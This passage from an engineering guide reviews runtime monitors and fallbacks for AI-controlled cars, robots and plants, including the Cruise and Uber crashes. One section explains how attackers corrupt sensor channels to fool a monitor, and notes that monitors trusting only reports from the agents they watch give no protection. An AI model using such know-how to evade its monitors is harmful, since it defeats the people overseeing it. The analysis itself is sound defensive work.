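On a shared road, the designer can still reduce how much the guard has to perceive. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, argue that a guard against collisions needs an object's distance and the line on the road that the car must not cross, but doesn't need to identify the object as a cyclist or a post. In all four fatal crashes they reviewed, each with a public investigation report, the driving software had failed to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path or had disregarded it. Their guard therefore checks only for obstacles that the learned perception has missed, and brakes if one poses a risk of collision.

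The guard uses a published geometric method called Depth Clustering, which involves no training. The scanner sends out a stack of laser beams at different vertical angles. The software then works upwards through the points where the beams land:

1. It assumes that the lowest beam has hit the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up.
3. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, set at 10 degrees, it treats the higher point as part of an obstacle.

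On a flat road the slope stays close to zero. When two beams land on an upright surface, the line between them is vertical, so the software is certain to detect the obstacle. The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be detected further away. Bansal and colleagues summarise this in a simple condition. The method always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

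*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software settings. Once a regulator or manufacturer decides how small an obstacle the car must detect, the condition gives the guaranteed detection distance, which determines the maximum safe speed.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues chose an obstacle 0.75 m high to represent the back of a saloon car. Assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, they calculated a maximum safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This speed implies a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 m, although the scanner has a range of 100 m. With the more cautious assumptions used earlier for the takeover distance, the maximum safe speed for the same 21 m falls to about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

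A better scanner helps a great deal. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published driving data recorded with a 64-beam scanner, compared with 32 beams on the simulated car. Bansal and colleagues calculated that, with Waymo's scanner, the method detects any obstacle at least half a metre high within 75 m. Under the cautious assumptions, this allows a speed of about 26 m/s (94 km/h).

They also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and posed a risk of collision. The detector adequately covered 7,402 of these, according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the human-made or automatic label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in ten the detector split one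 vehicle into two boxes. The result is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own detector. The same vehicle also appears in many consecutive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

The guarantee holds only if the beams reach the obstacle and return, which very absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent. At least one beam must also land on the road in front of the obstacle, so the Waymo scanner needs other sensors to help detect obstacles within about 7 m. The obstacle must also be wide enough, at least 17 cm at a distance of 75 m.

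Bansal and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that haze cuts a scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, and on the cautious assumptions the car could then drive at up to about 5 m/s (18 km/h). In dense fog it could not move. The guard therefore also needs a reliable measurement of visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

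Two further gaps matter more for city driving. The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a car that pulls out of a side street. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The real software then filters out noise and groups the remaining points into objects, and a mistake in either of these later steps could remove an obstacle that the first step found.

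### What a laser certificate leaves open

Certified Control handles snow better than Perception Simplex. Snowflakes reflect the laser beams before the beams reach the road, which violates a condition of the Perception Simplex guarantee. In Certified Control, the monitor checks only a certificate of laser readings selected by the AI component, which can leave those reflections out. Both designs still depend on the scanner working correctly.

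The certificate can miss a tall, thin pole or a thin object that leans across the lane. It also doesn't cover anything that may enter the lane next, such as a child behind a parked van. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules for crossing traffic, but the monitor would then need evidence of where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving.

The monitor also checks each certificate separately, so if another vehicle briefly hides a lane marking, the monitor can't use the marking's position from a moment earlier. Jackson and colleagues propose letting evidence build up over several frames, or tolerating a sparse patch of laser points if it doesn't persist. Either change would reduce unnecessary stops, but it would add to the 32 lines of code that were easy to verify. Engineers would then have to show that the monitor won't mistake a real obstacle for a temporary gap.

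### Letting the guard use some learned information

A guard without lane information may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends Perception Simplex by giving the guard the lane boundaries that the learned perception estimates. The guard still detects obstacles with its own laser method. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

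Safety standards generally forbid this use of unverified information, so the researchers worked out when it preserves the original guarantee. They drew the driving software as a network of functions, with arrows showing which outputs each function uses, and sorted the learned functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector:

| Relation to the learned obstacle detector | Example | May the guard use its output? |
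|---|---|---|
| Independent: no chain of arrows connects them in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector uses its output | Preprocessing of the sensor data | No, because one fault could disable both the detector and the guard |
| Downstream: it uses the obstacle detector's output | Route planning | Not for now, because this creates a feedback loop that the analysis doesn't cover |

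The guard is still guaranteed to prevent a collision only if the learned obstacle detector is the only component that fails. If lane detection fails too, neither version of the guard offers a guarantee, but an accident can be more likely with the new one. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 10 percent of the time, an unguarded obstacle fault causes one 90 percent of the time, and a lane fault misleads the new guard half the time. When both faults occur together, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 10 percent with the original guard, about 50 percent with the new one and 91 percent with none. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but that depends on how often both functions fail together.

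Their definition of independence allows two functions to share a cause of failure, so it doesn't settle this. In their main experiment, one end-to-end driving model produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. Glare or dirt on the camera could spoil both outputs, even though neither feeds into the other. An engineer who wants to use this method should therefore check for shared causes of failure as well as for one function's output feeding into the other. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But engineers can verify brakes by conventional methods, and they can't verify learned lane detection that way.

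The method improved performance in simulation. The researchers made the driving model miss an obstacle close to the car's lane and ran the scenario ten times. The original guard stopped the car unnecessarily in nine runs. When the guard had lane information, the car finished seven of the ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded model hit it every time, but both guards always stopped the car before a collision.

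The researchers also tested communication from the guard to the planner. Before braking, the guard sends the planner the obstacle's location and checks the new path the planner proposes. The guard still brakes if that path fails the check, so this doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a separate simulator, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping in front of it.

These tests used stationary obstacles. The main ones took place in clear daylight without traffic, and the researchers assumed that lane detection was correct. They did not test both directions of communication together in one car, because the driving model in the main experiment could not accept instructions from the guard.

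### When two situations produce the same readings

Better software can't make up for information that the sensors don't provide. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every monitor, learned or conventional. They consider two situations that call for different decisions. An action, such as driving on, is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Three quantities describe the monitor's position:

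- ᾱ is the limit on how often the monitor may approve something unsafe in the dangerous situation.
- β is the limit on how often it may refuse the useful action in the harmless situation.
- δ measures how far the monitor's readings differ between the two situations. It is 0 if the readings follow exactly the same distribution and 1 if they always tell the situations apart.

The theorem states that

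ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof starts with the harmless situation, where the monitor approves the action with probability at least 1 − β. Its decision depends only on its readings and perhaps some random choices, so the probability of approval can be lower by at most δ in the dangerous situation. The monitor therefore approves the unsafe action with probability at least 1 − β − δ. This probability can't exceed ᾱ, so ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

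The laser certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size and shape. The car may drive over the bag but must stop for the rock. If the designer allows the monitor to approve driving into the rock only once in a thousand cases (ᾱ = 0.001), the car must also stop for the bag in some cases, and the table shows how often.

| How well the readings separate bag and rock (δ) | Unnecessary stops for the bag (minimum β) |
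|---|---|
| 0 (identical readings) | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.9% |

The monitor can't be both reliable and useful if harmless objects and hazards produce identical readings. Even if a second sensor raises δ to 0.9, the car still stops for about one bag in ten.

More readings of the same kind may not help in time, and they won't help at all if the readings don't differ between a bag and a rock. For simple sensors with random, independent errors, Wan and colleagues show that δ grows at most with the square root of the number of readings. Suppose swapping a bag for a rock shifts each reading by a tenth of its usual random error. To reduce unnecessary stops to 1 percent, the monitor would need at least about 390 readings. At ten readings a second, this takes 39 seconds, while a car at 15 m/s covers the 30 m takeover distance in two seconds.

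Wan and colleagues don't conclude that such systems are unsafe. The designer can rule out one of the situations in advance, permit only actions that are safe in both, or hand over to the fallback. The reactor's interlock against feeding a cold vessel uses the first option, because it prevents the build-up of material that the trip's thermometer can't detect. The car could use the second by slowing down early and steering around the object, whether it's a bag or a rock, if the next lane is free.

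### Attacks on the monitor's measurements

An attacker may make a dangerous situation look safe to the monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller may manage the network and a monitor decides when a verified fallback should take over. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can easily control. Earlier work on such monitors assumed that measurement errors were absent or random. Engineers can measure the rate of random errors and allow for it, but an attacker can choose the error and its timing to do the most harm.

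Redundant thermometers illustrate the main result. If a reactor has two, and one reads 150 °C while the other reads 190 °C, the monitor can't tell which one the attacker controls. If it has three accurate thermometers and the attacker controls one, the other two still agree. In general, protection against *q* corrupted channels requires that the remaining channels still determine whether the plant is safe after any 2*q* are removed. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for this type of monitor. If it fails, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical measurements. This corresponds to δ = 0 in the theorem by Wan and colleagues.

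The monitor needs to know only what bears on the plant's safety. In Al-Eryani's example network, a monitor that had to reconstruct the complete state could tolerate one corrupted channel. It could tolerate two if it only had to detect an outage in a single cell, and three if only the total load mattered. Trusted sensors help even more. With three base-station counters that an attacker can't influence, the tolerable number rose from two to six, every untrusted channel in the network. However, these numbers are sensitive to errors in the network model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of a fraction of a percent could change the tolerable number threefold.

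Digital signatures prove which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is correct, because the device may be compromised or someone may have fed it false input. The signatures in Certified Control, for example, don't stop an outsider from shining false signals into the scanner. Perception Simplex excludes such attacks from its guarantee. A monitor with a single scanner can't tolerate even one corrupted channel. Adding a camera and a radar gives the car three channels only if each can determine on its own whether the path is clear.

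Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor provides no protection if it relies only on messages from the agents it watches. The designer of the reactor's trip should therefore not replace the thermometer with the optimiser's report of the temperature, however accurate that report has been. Even a monitor with enough trusted sensors remains open to nuisance attacks, in which someone who can push the plant up to the takeover limit triggers the fallback whenever they like.

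### Learned monitors

If conventional sensors can't supply enough information, the designer may add a second learned component to check the first. Many such monitors look for inputs unlike the examples used in training. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews this field and explains why designers need more than simple sensors. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A basic laser sensor can't tell them apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be hard to use.

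Unfamiliar inputs take several forms. A network trained on street images without dogs has no correct label for a dog that crosses the road. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may fail on people in winter coats, and a vehicle detector may fail on an overturned truck. Fog or a faulty camera changes the whole image. Attackers can also paint lines on the road that the network mistakes for lane markings.

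A network can read an unfamiliar input correctly and misread a familiar one. At the time of the survey, the best model on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, still misclassified about 9 percent of test images, even though these resembled the training data. Suppose a car's camera takes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The network misreads 20 of the unfamiliar images and 1 percent of the rest, which is 99. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only 20 of the 119 errors, and it would raise 80 false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by whether it detects wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs.

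The monitor can't rely on the network's own confidence, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Another approach is to prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such proofs have so far worked only for relatively simple systems and not for a car's object detector. They also wouldn't settle the main question of whether the answer is correct, because a network can consistently give the same wrong answer.

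A second perception network with different training data will probably catch some of the first one's errors. Bloomfield and Rushby reject multiplying the two failure probabilities, which would turn a miss rate of one hazard in 10,000 for each network into one in 100 million for both. They argue that some scenes are hard for every network, and that nobody can show by testing that failures are independent at such low rates. They give the example of a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, and doubt that any test set would have included it. A learned monitor is still worth having if it reduces how often an assured guard has to act, but it can't replace that guard in the safety argument.

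### Guards in commercial driverless cars

Some of the best-known guards from the car industry check the planner's actions but not the perception behind them. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for distances and manoeuvres that should prevent all accidents if every road user follows them. Nvidia's Safety Force Field is also meant to keep the car from creating unsafe situations. Engineers can state and check such rules precisely. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that both proposals rely on the same local model of the car's surroundings as the planner. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner and the guard both act as if the pedestrian were not there.

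Jackson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It uses the car's full perception system, so it can intervene early and avoid many false alarms, but that system is probably too complex for anyone to verify the whole arrangement. Manufacturers' claims that their driving rules are formally proven may therefore be true but cover only the easier part of the problem. Buyers and regulators should ask where the monitor gets its information and which sensors and software it shares with the planner.

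Automatic emergency braking can have its own perception, and some versions use no machine learning. A US rule finalised in 2024 required it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. A US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. A braking system also would not prevent some hazards that aren't collisions. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services.

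Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to combine these parts. In the table, the "rule checker" is a guard like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the "backup" is a conventional guard with its own simple perception.

| Arrangement | Assurance of the whole |
|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and planning alone | None |
| 2. With a backup | Assured, for hazards that the backup can detect and resolve |
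| 3. With a rule checker that uses the planner's local model | None, because one perception error can mislead both |
| 4. With the same rule checker and a backup | Assured by the backup, which should have to act less often than in 2 |
| 5. With a rule checker that has its own learned perception | None, though it may perform better than 3 |
| 6. With several different perception systems that build one shared local model for the planner and rule checker | Weak |
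| 7. Arrangement 6 with a backup | Assured by the backup, which should have to act less often than in 4 |
| 8. Arrangement 7 with several backups for different driving conditions | Assured, with better-suited interventions |

Every assured arrangement includes a backup that doesn't use AI. The learned layers make the car more practical by handling most problems before the backup has to brake. Nuclear power plants use a similar sequence. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards a limit, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail.

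The rule checker could have separate perception, as in arrangement 5, and use a much simpler local model that treats every object as a box with a safety margin around it. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody has a convincing way to show that the simpler model is more trustworthy, and that disagreements between two models can cause false alarms. Merging the models also carries risks, as the fatal Uber crash of 2018 showed.

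The eighth arrangement fits each backup to a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a camera with conventional image processing could see further ahead, so the car could slow down earlier. Another component has to recognise the current conditions and select the right backup, and the whole argument depends on that component. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI. A verified map and a satellite navigation position might be enough to identify a motorway, though the car would have to switch to the more cautious backup if it met temporary roadworks or lost the signal.

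How much a backup has to perceive also depends on what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby report an argument that thousands of different mistakes can lead to an emergency, but in the last second a car can only brake or steer away. On this view, a simple backup doesn't have to understand how the danger arose. It still has to detect the danger in time and choose the right response.

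## Choosing the fallback action and limiting false alarms

Once the monitor has detected a danger, the fallback has to make the situation safer. This is easy for equipment that becomes safe when it loses power or fuel. It is much harder for equipment that has to keep moving or balancing, because the fallback then has to control the equipment and can cause an accident if it acts at the wrong moment. The choice of fallback also affects how many false alarms the owner can accept. A factory may lose a few hours of production to an unnecessary stop, but a vehicle that stops unnecessarily on a motorway may cause a collision.

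### Equipment that can simply stop

The reactor's fallback only has to close the feed valve. Engineers can choose a valve that a spring closes when power or air pressure fails, so many breakdowns of the trip also stop the feed. Bloomfield and Rushby give another example of a safe failure, a train that halts when it fails. The railway loses some service but can remove the train and recover.

Designers still have to decide what to switch off. A fallback that cut all electrical power would stop the coolant pump, but the reactor needs cooling even after the feed has stopped. A robot arm is safe without power only if its brakes close by themselves. Otherwise a raised arm sinks onto anyone underneath. If the arm has pinned someone against a table when the power is cut, the brakes keep them trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

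### Equipment that has to keep going

A car in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can't safely stop where it is. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore give the guard, which they call a safety supervisor, a reduced driving ability of its own. It must be able to perform several manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road, and behave predictably enough for engineers to assure its safety.

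To reach the side of the road, the supervisor has to locate the lanes, find a gap in the traffic, predict whether the gap will stay open, and steer into it. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, the supervisor, like the main driving system, has its own components for observing the road, analysing the situation, planning and carrying out the plan. They prefer algorithms based on explicit models, which engineers can follow, but the supervisor is still a second, simpler driving system. Every ability that the fallback needs makes the supervisor harder to verify, and having to recognise traffic makes it subject to the limits of perception again.

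| Equipment | Fallback action | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Close the feed valve | The valve and the cooling |
| Robot arm | Cut the motor power | The brakes |
| Car on a motorway | Drive to the hard shoulder and stop | Steering, brakes and perception of lanes and traffic, for perhaps 30 seconds |
| Walking robot | Sit or kneel, then switch off | Motors, balance sensors and balance controller, for a few seconds |
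| Aircraft | Fly to an airport and land | Flight controls, navigation and power, possibly for hours |

A car's fallback only has to work briefly, which makes a random failure during use less likely. If a fallback fails at random once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a 30-second pull-over is about 8 in 100 million. An aircraft three hours from an airport needs its fallback for 360 times as long, which raises the chance to 3 in 100,000. The short duration doesn't protect against design mistakes, such as a fallback that misidentifies a bus lane as the hard shoulder.

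The supervisor may also fail while the main system is working. Törngren and colleagues require the car to end its journey in that case, because it would otherwise continue unsupervised. The AI component then has to stop the car without supervision, so the designer should keep the stopping maneuver as short and simple as the road allows.

Restricting where the equipment operates, as with a shuttle on its own track, can make the fallback much simpler. A car meant for motorways needs a more capable fallback, which the manufacturer then has to assure.

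### Walking robots

A standing humanoid robot falls over when it loses power. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that robots on two or four legs rely on continuous active control to keep their balance. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 600 joules when it falls, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from 3 m. An emergency stop that cuts the power, the standard fallback for a robot arm, can therefore injure the person it should protect.

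The robot could instead sit or kneel before it switches off. To do this, it needs working motors, joint sensors and a balance controller, and it may have to start the movement in mid-stride while carrying a load. If the balance controller is a trained network, the guard again contains a learned component. Alternatively, the owner can keep people further away than the robot can reach when it falls. Cutting the power is then safe for them, but the robot can't work beside anyone.

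Standards for these machines are still in preparation. According to a proposal for a new standard circulated by MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that actively keep their balance. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address robots in industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels they have. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

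The German institute DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. It excludes the hazards of potentially explosive environments, nuclear sites and dangerous loads such as molten metal, so it would not fully cover a walking robot that inspects a chemical plant with flammable vapours. Until the standard appears, manufacturers have to justify the fallback through their own hazard analysis. An assessor should ask them to demonstrate the fallback with the robot in its worst posture and carrying its heaviest load, not only standing still.

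### The San Francisco crash of October 2023

A fallback can do serious harm even when nothing has broken. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

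A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped, but within a tenth of a second it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

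Exponent traced the second movement to a series of errors:

1. Just before the impact, the laser scanners that supplied the collision detector could see only the pedestrian's raised leg.
2. The collision detector relied on the tracked position of the object, which was wrong, and registered an impact on the side of the car instead of the front.
3. For a side impact, the software selected a stop in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have selected an emergency stop.
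4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The taxi finally stopped because the trapped pedestrian made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software registered as a degraded condition. According to Koopman (2024) in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

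Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. Cruise recalled the software in 950 units and said that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update.

The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee minimal risk. He argues that the taxi should have waited for its remote assistance staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still moving. He also suggests that earlier public criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to automate the pull-over. The investigation doesn't establish that motive, but designers elsewhere will face the same pressure.

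The pull-over was part of the taxi's driving software. A separate guard that can pull over would also have to decide whether to move after a collision, and it would need much better evidence for moving than for staying put. Before moving, it has to establish that nobody is under or beside the car, and the collision may have left a person where its sensors can't detect them. Staying put mainly delays traffic on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but on a motorway a stationary car may be hit from behind, so a rule never to move after a collision would be unsafe there. The designer could make the rule depend on the type of road, but would then also have to verify the map.

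### What false alarms cost

Each false alarm makes the equipment carry out its fallback unnecessarily. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a shadow while a lorry follows 30 m behind at the same speed. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the lorry hits the car at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the monitor instead withdraws the alarm after half a second, the car loses only 3 m/s. The gap has closed by less than 4 m when the lorry driver reacts, and a collision is easy to avoid. It is therefore worth designing a braking monitor to release the brakes as soon as it can rule out the danger, but not merely because it has lost track of an obstacle.

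In a plant, false alarms mainly cause lost production, although restarting can also be hazardous. Suppose the reactor's optimiser raises output by 2 percent, equivalent to about 175 hours of production a year. If each false trip stops production for eight hours, 22 trips a year cancel the gain.

False alarms outnumber genuine ones because real danger is rare. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If the AI component causes a real emergency once every 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each genuine one. Successive checks aren't independent, so the real figures will differ, but the imbalance is typical.

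After a few dozen false alarms, operators have good reason to expect that the next one will be false too. They may raise the threshold, add a delay, or switch the monitor off. Each change reduces false alarms but can also make the monitor miss a real emergency or act too late. Better measurement is a safer remedy. If a reactor trips only when two of three thermometers read above the limit, one faulty thermometer can neither cause a false trip nor prevent a necessary one.

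### The Tempe crash of March 2018

Uber's test cars show how concern about false alarms can weaken several protections at once. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the driving software classified her.

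| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
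| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. A guard that needs only an object's position and movement, not its type, would avoid this particular mistake.

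At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began.

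Once that second had passed, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

By the investigators' figures, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. If only the suppression had been removed, the car would have slowed by only about 9 mph before the impact, because under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². An engineer who reviewed only the suppression period could easily have missed this limit.

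The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system turned it off whenever the computer was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brake module had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

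Uber relied on the operator because the factory braking was off and Uber's own braking was suppressed. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

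Uber had solved both technical obstacles by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands took priority, so the factory system could stay on. It had also removed the suppression and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. The result is encouraging for slow traffic but is weak evidence about faster roads.

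### Acting at the last safe moment

Waiting is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms if the monitor still acts in time. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, starts its recovery manoeuvre when impact with the terrain is imminent, according to DefenceTalk. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

Late action suits a fighter because pilots often fly low or dive on purpose. Suppose an aircraft descending at 100 m/s needs 300 m of height to pull out. A system that acts two seconds early takes over at 500 m and prevents every manoeuvre in which the pilot meant to start pulling out between 500 m and 300 m. Pilots would soon want to switch it off. In practice, an intervention can therefore be defined as a nuisance if it comes when a competent pilot might still have been about to recover. If attentive pilots always pull up at least a second before the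 last possible moment, a system that waits until that last moment will interrupt only those who have lost consciousness or haven't noticed the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into terrain and states that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The system remains in service, and technicians were maintaining it in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

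Before the system entered service, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The test formula given earlier therefore gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 550 fails, if real emergencies resemble the tests. The number of aircraft saved shows that the system works in real emergencies, but a full assessment would also need to count unnecessary recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent.

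The F-16 system also has an easier task than a car's safety monitor. The ground doesn't move, the same recovery manoeuvre works in most situations, and the sky above is usually empty. A false recovery may spoil an attack run, but it seldom endangers anyone.

Uber's suppression differed from this kind of waiting because it began when the car could no longer avoid the crash. Any confirmation period adds to the delay in the takeover calculation, so at 20 m/s a one-second check requires the monitor to start 20 m earlier. If the monitor can't detect the hazard that early, the designer has to lower the car's speed or drop the check.

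### False braking in ordinary cars

One fault can cause both false braking and missed hazards. Justia's *Ford Escape 2023* reproduces a 2024 recall notice for cars whose radar modules Ford had misaligned during production. Adaptive cruise control could mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path and slow or stop the car unexpectedly. Automatic emergency braking depended on the same radar and could partly or completely stop working.

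A driver of such a car would notice the unexpected slowing, but probably not the weakened emergency braking. Dealers adjusted the angle of the radar. If the manufacturer had instead made the software ignore more radar signals, the cars would have braked less often for bridges, but their emergency braking might have become even weaker. A rise in false alarms is therefore a reason to inspect the sensors before changing the threshold.

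The recall concerns adaptive cruise control, so it doesn't establish how often automatic emergency braking activates falsely. To measure that rate, a regulator needs the number of false activations and the distance driven. Complaints alone are a poor substitute, because many drivers won't report a brief jolt and some will report justified braking. By the test formula, a manufacturer would need to drive 30,000 km without a false activation to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 km.

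### Checks on a monitor in service

The owner should record the sensor data for every intervention and have someone who isn't responsible for production judge whether it was genuine, false or unclear. The owner should also calculate the rate separately for each software version and set of operating conditions, because an average over easy and difficult roads can hide a problem. A sudden drop in interventions after an update needs an explanation, because the AI component may have improved or someone may have made the monitor less sensitive. To find out which, an engineer can replay recorded emergencies through the old and new versions of the monitor and compare when each acts.

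The assessor should also ask for a list of every delay between the first sign of danger and the full effect of the fallback, including those from confirmation periods, filters that smooth the sensor readings, and limits on how quickly the brakes or valves may move. The total has to match the delay in the takeover calculation.

Overrides can make a well-designed trip much less reliable. If a trip has a pfd of 0.001 but staff bypass it for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, its average pfd rises to 0.011, which lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. This assumes that demands are no less likely during those hours. Each override should therefore expire automatically, show an alarm while it is active, and leave a record of who used it and why. Frequent overrides during one operation, such as start-up, suggest that the limits don't suit that operation and need review.

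When adding AI to existing equipment, the engineer should list the original protective functions and test each one with the AI component in control. If one is turned off, the owner has to show that its replacement covers everything the original did. In Tempe, a test with a dummy pedestrian would have shown that neither the original system nor its replacement braked hard.

Developers should test the fallback with incorrect as well as correct information. For a car, the incorrect information could include a collision registered on the wrong side, an object that disappears from tracking just before impact, and a mislabelled lane edge. The car should stay where it is until it has positive evidence that moving is safe, unless the road makes stopping there too dangerous.

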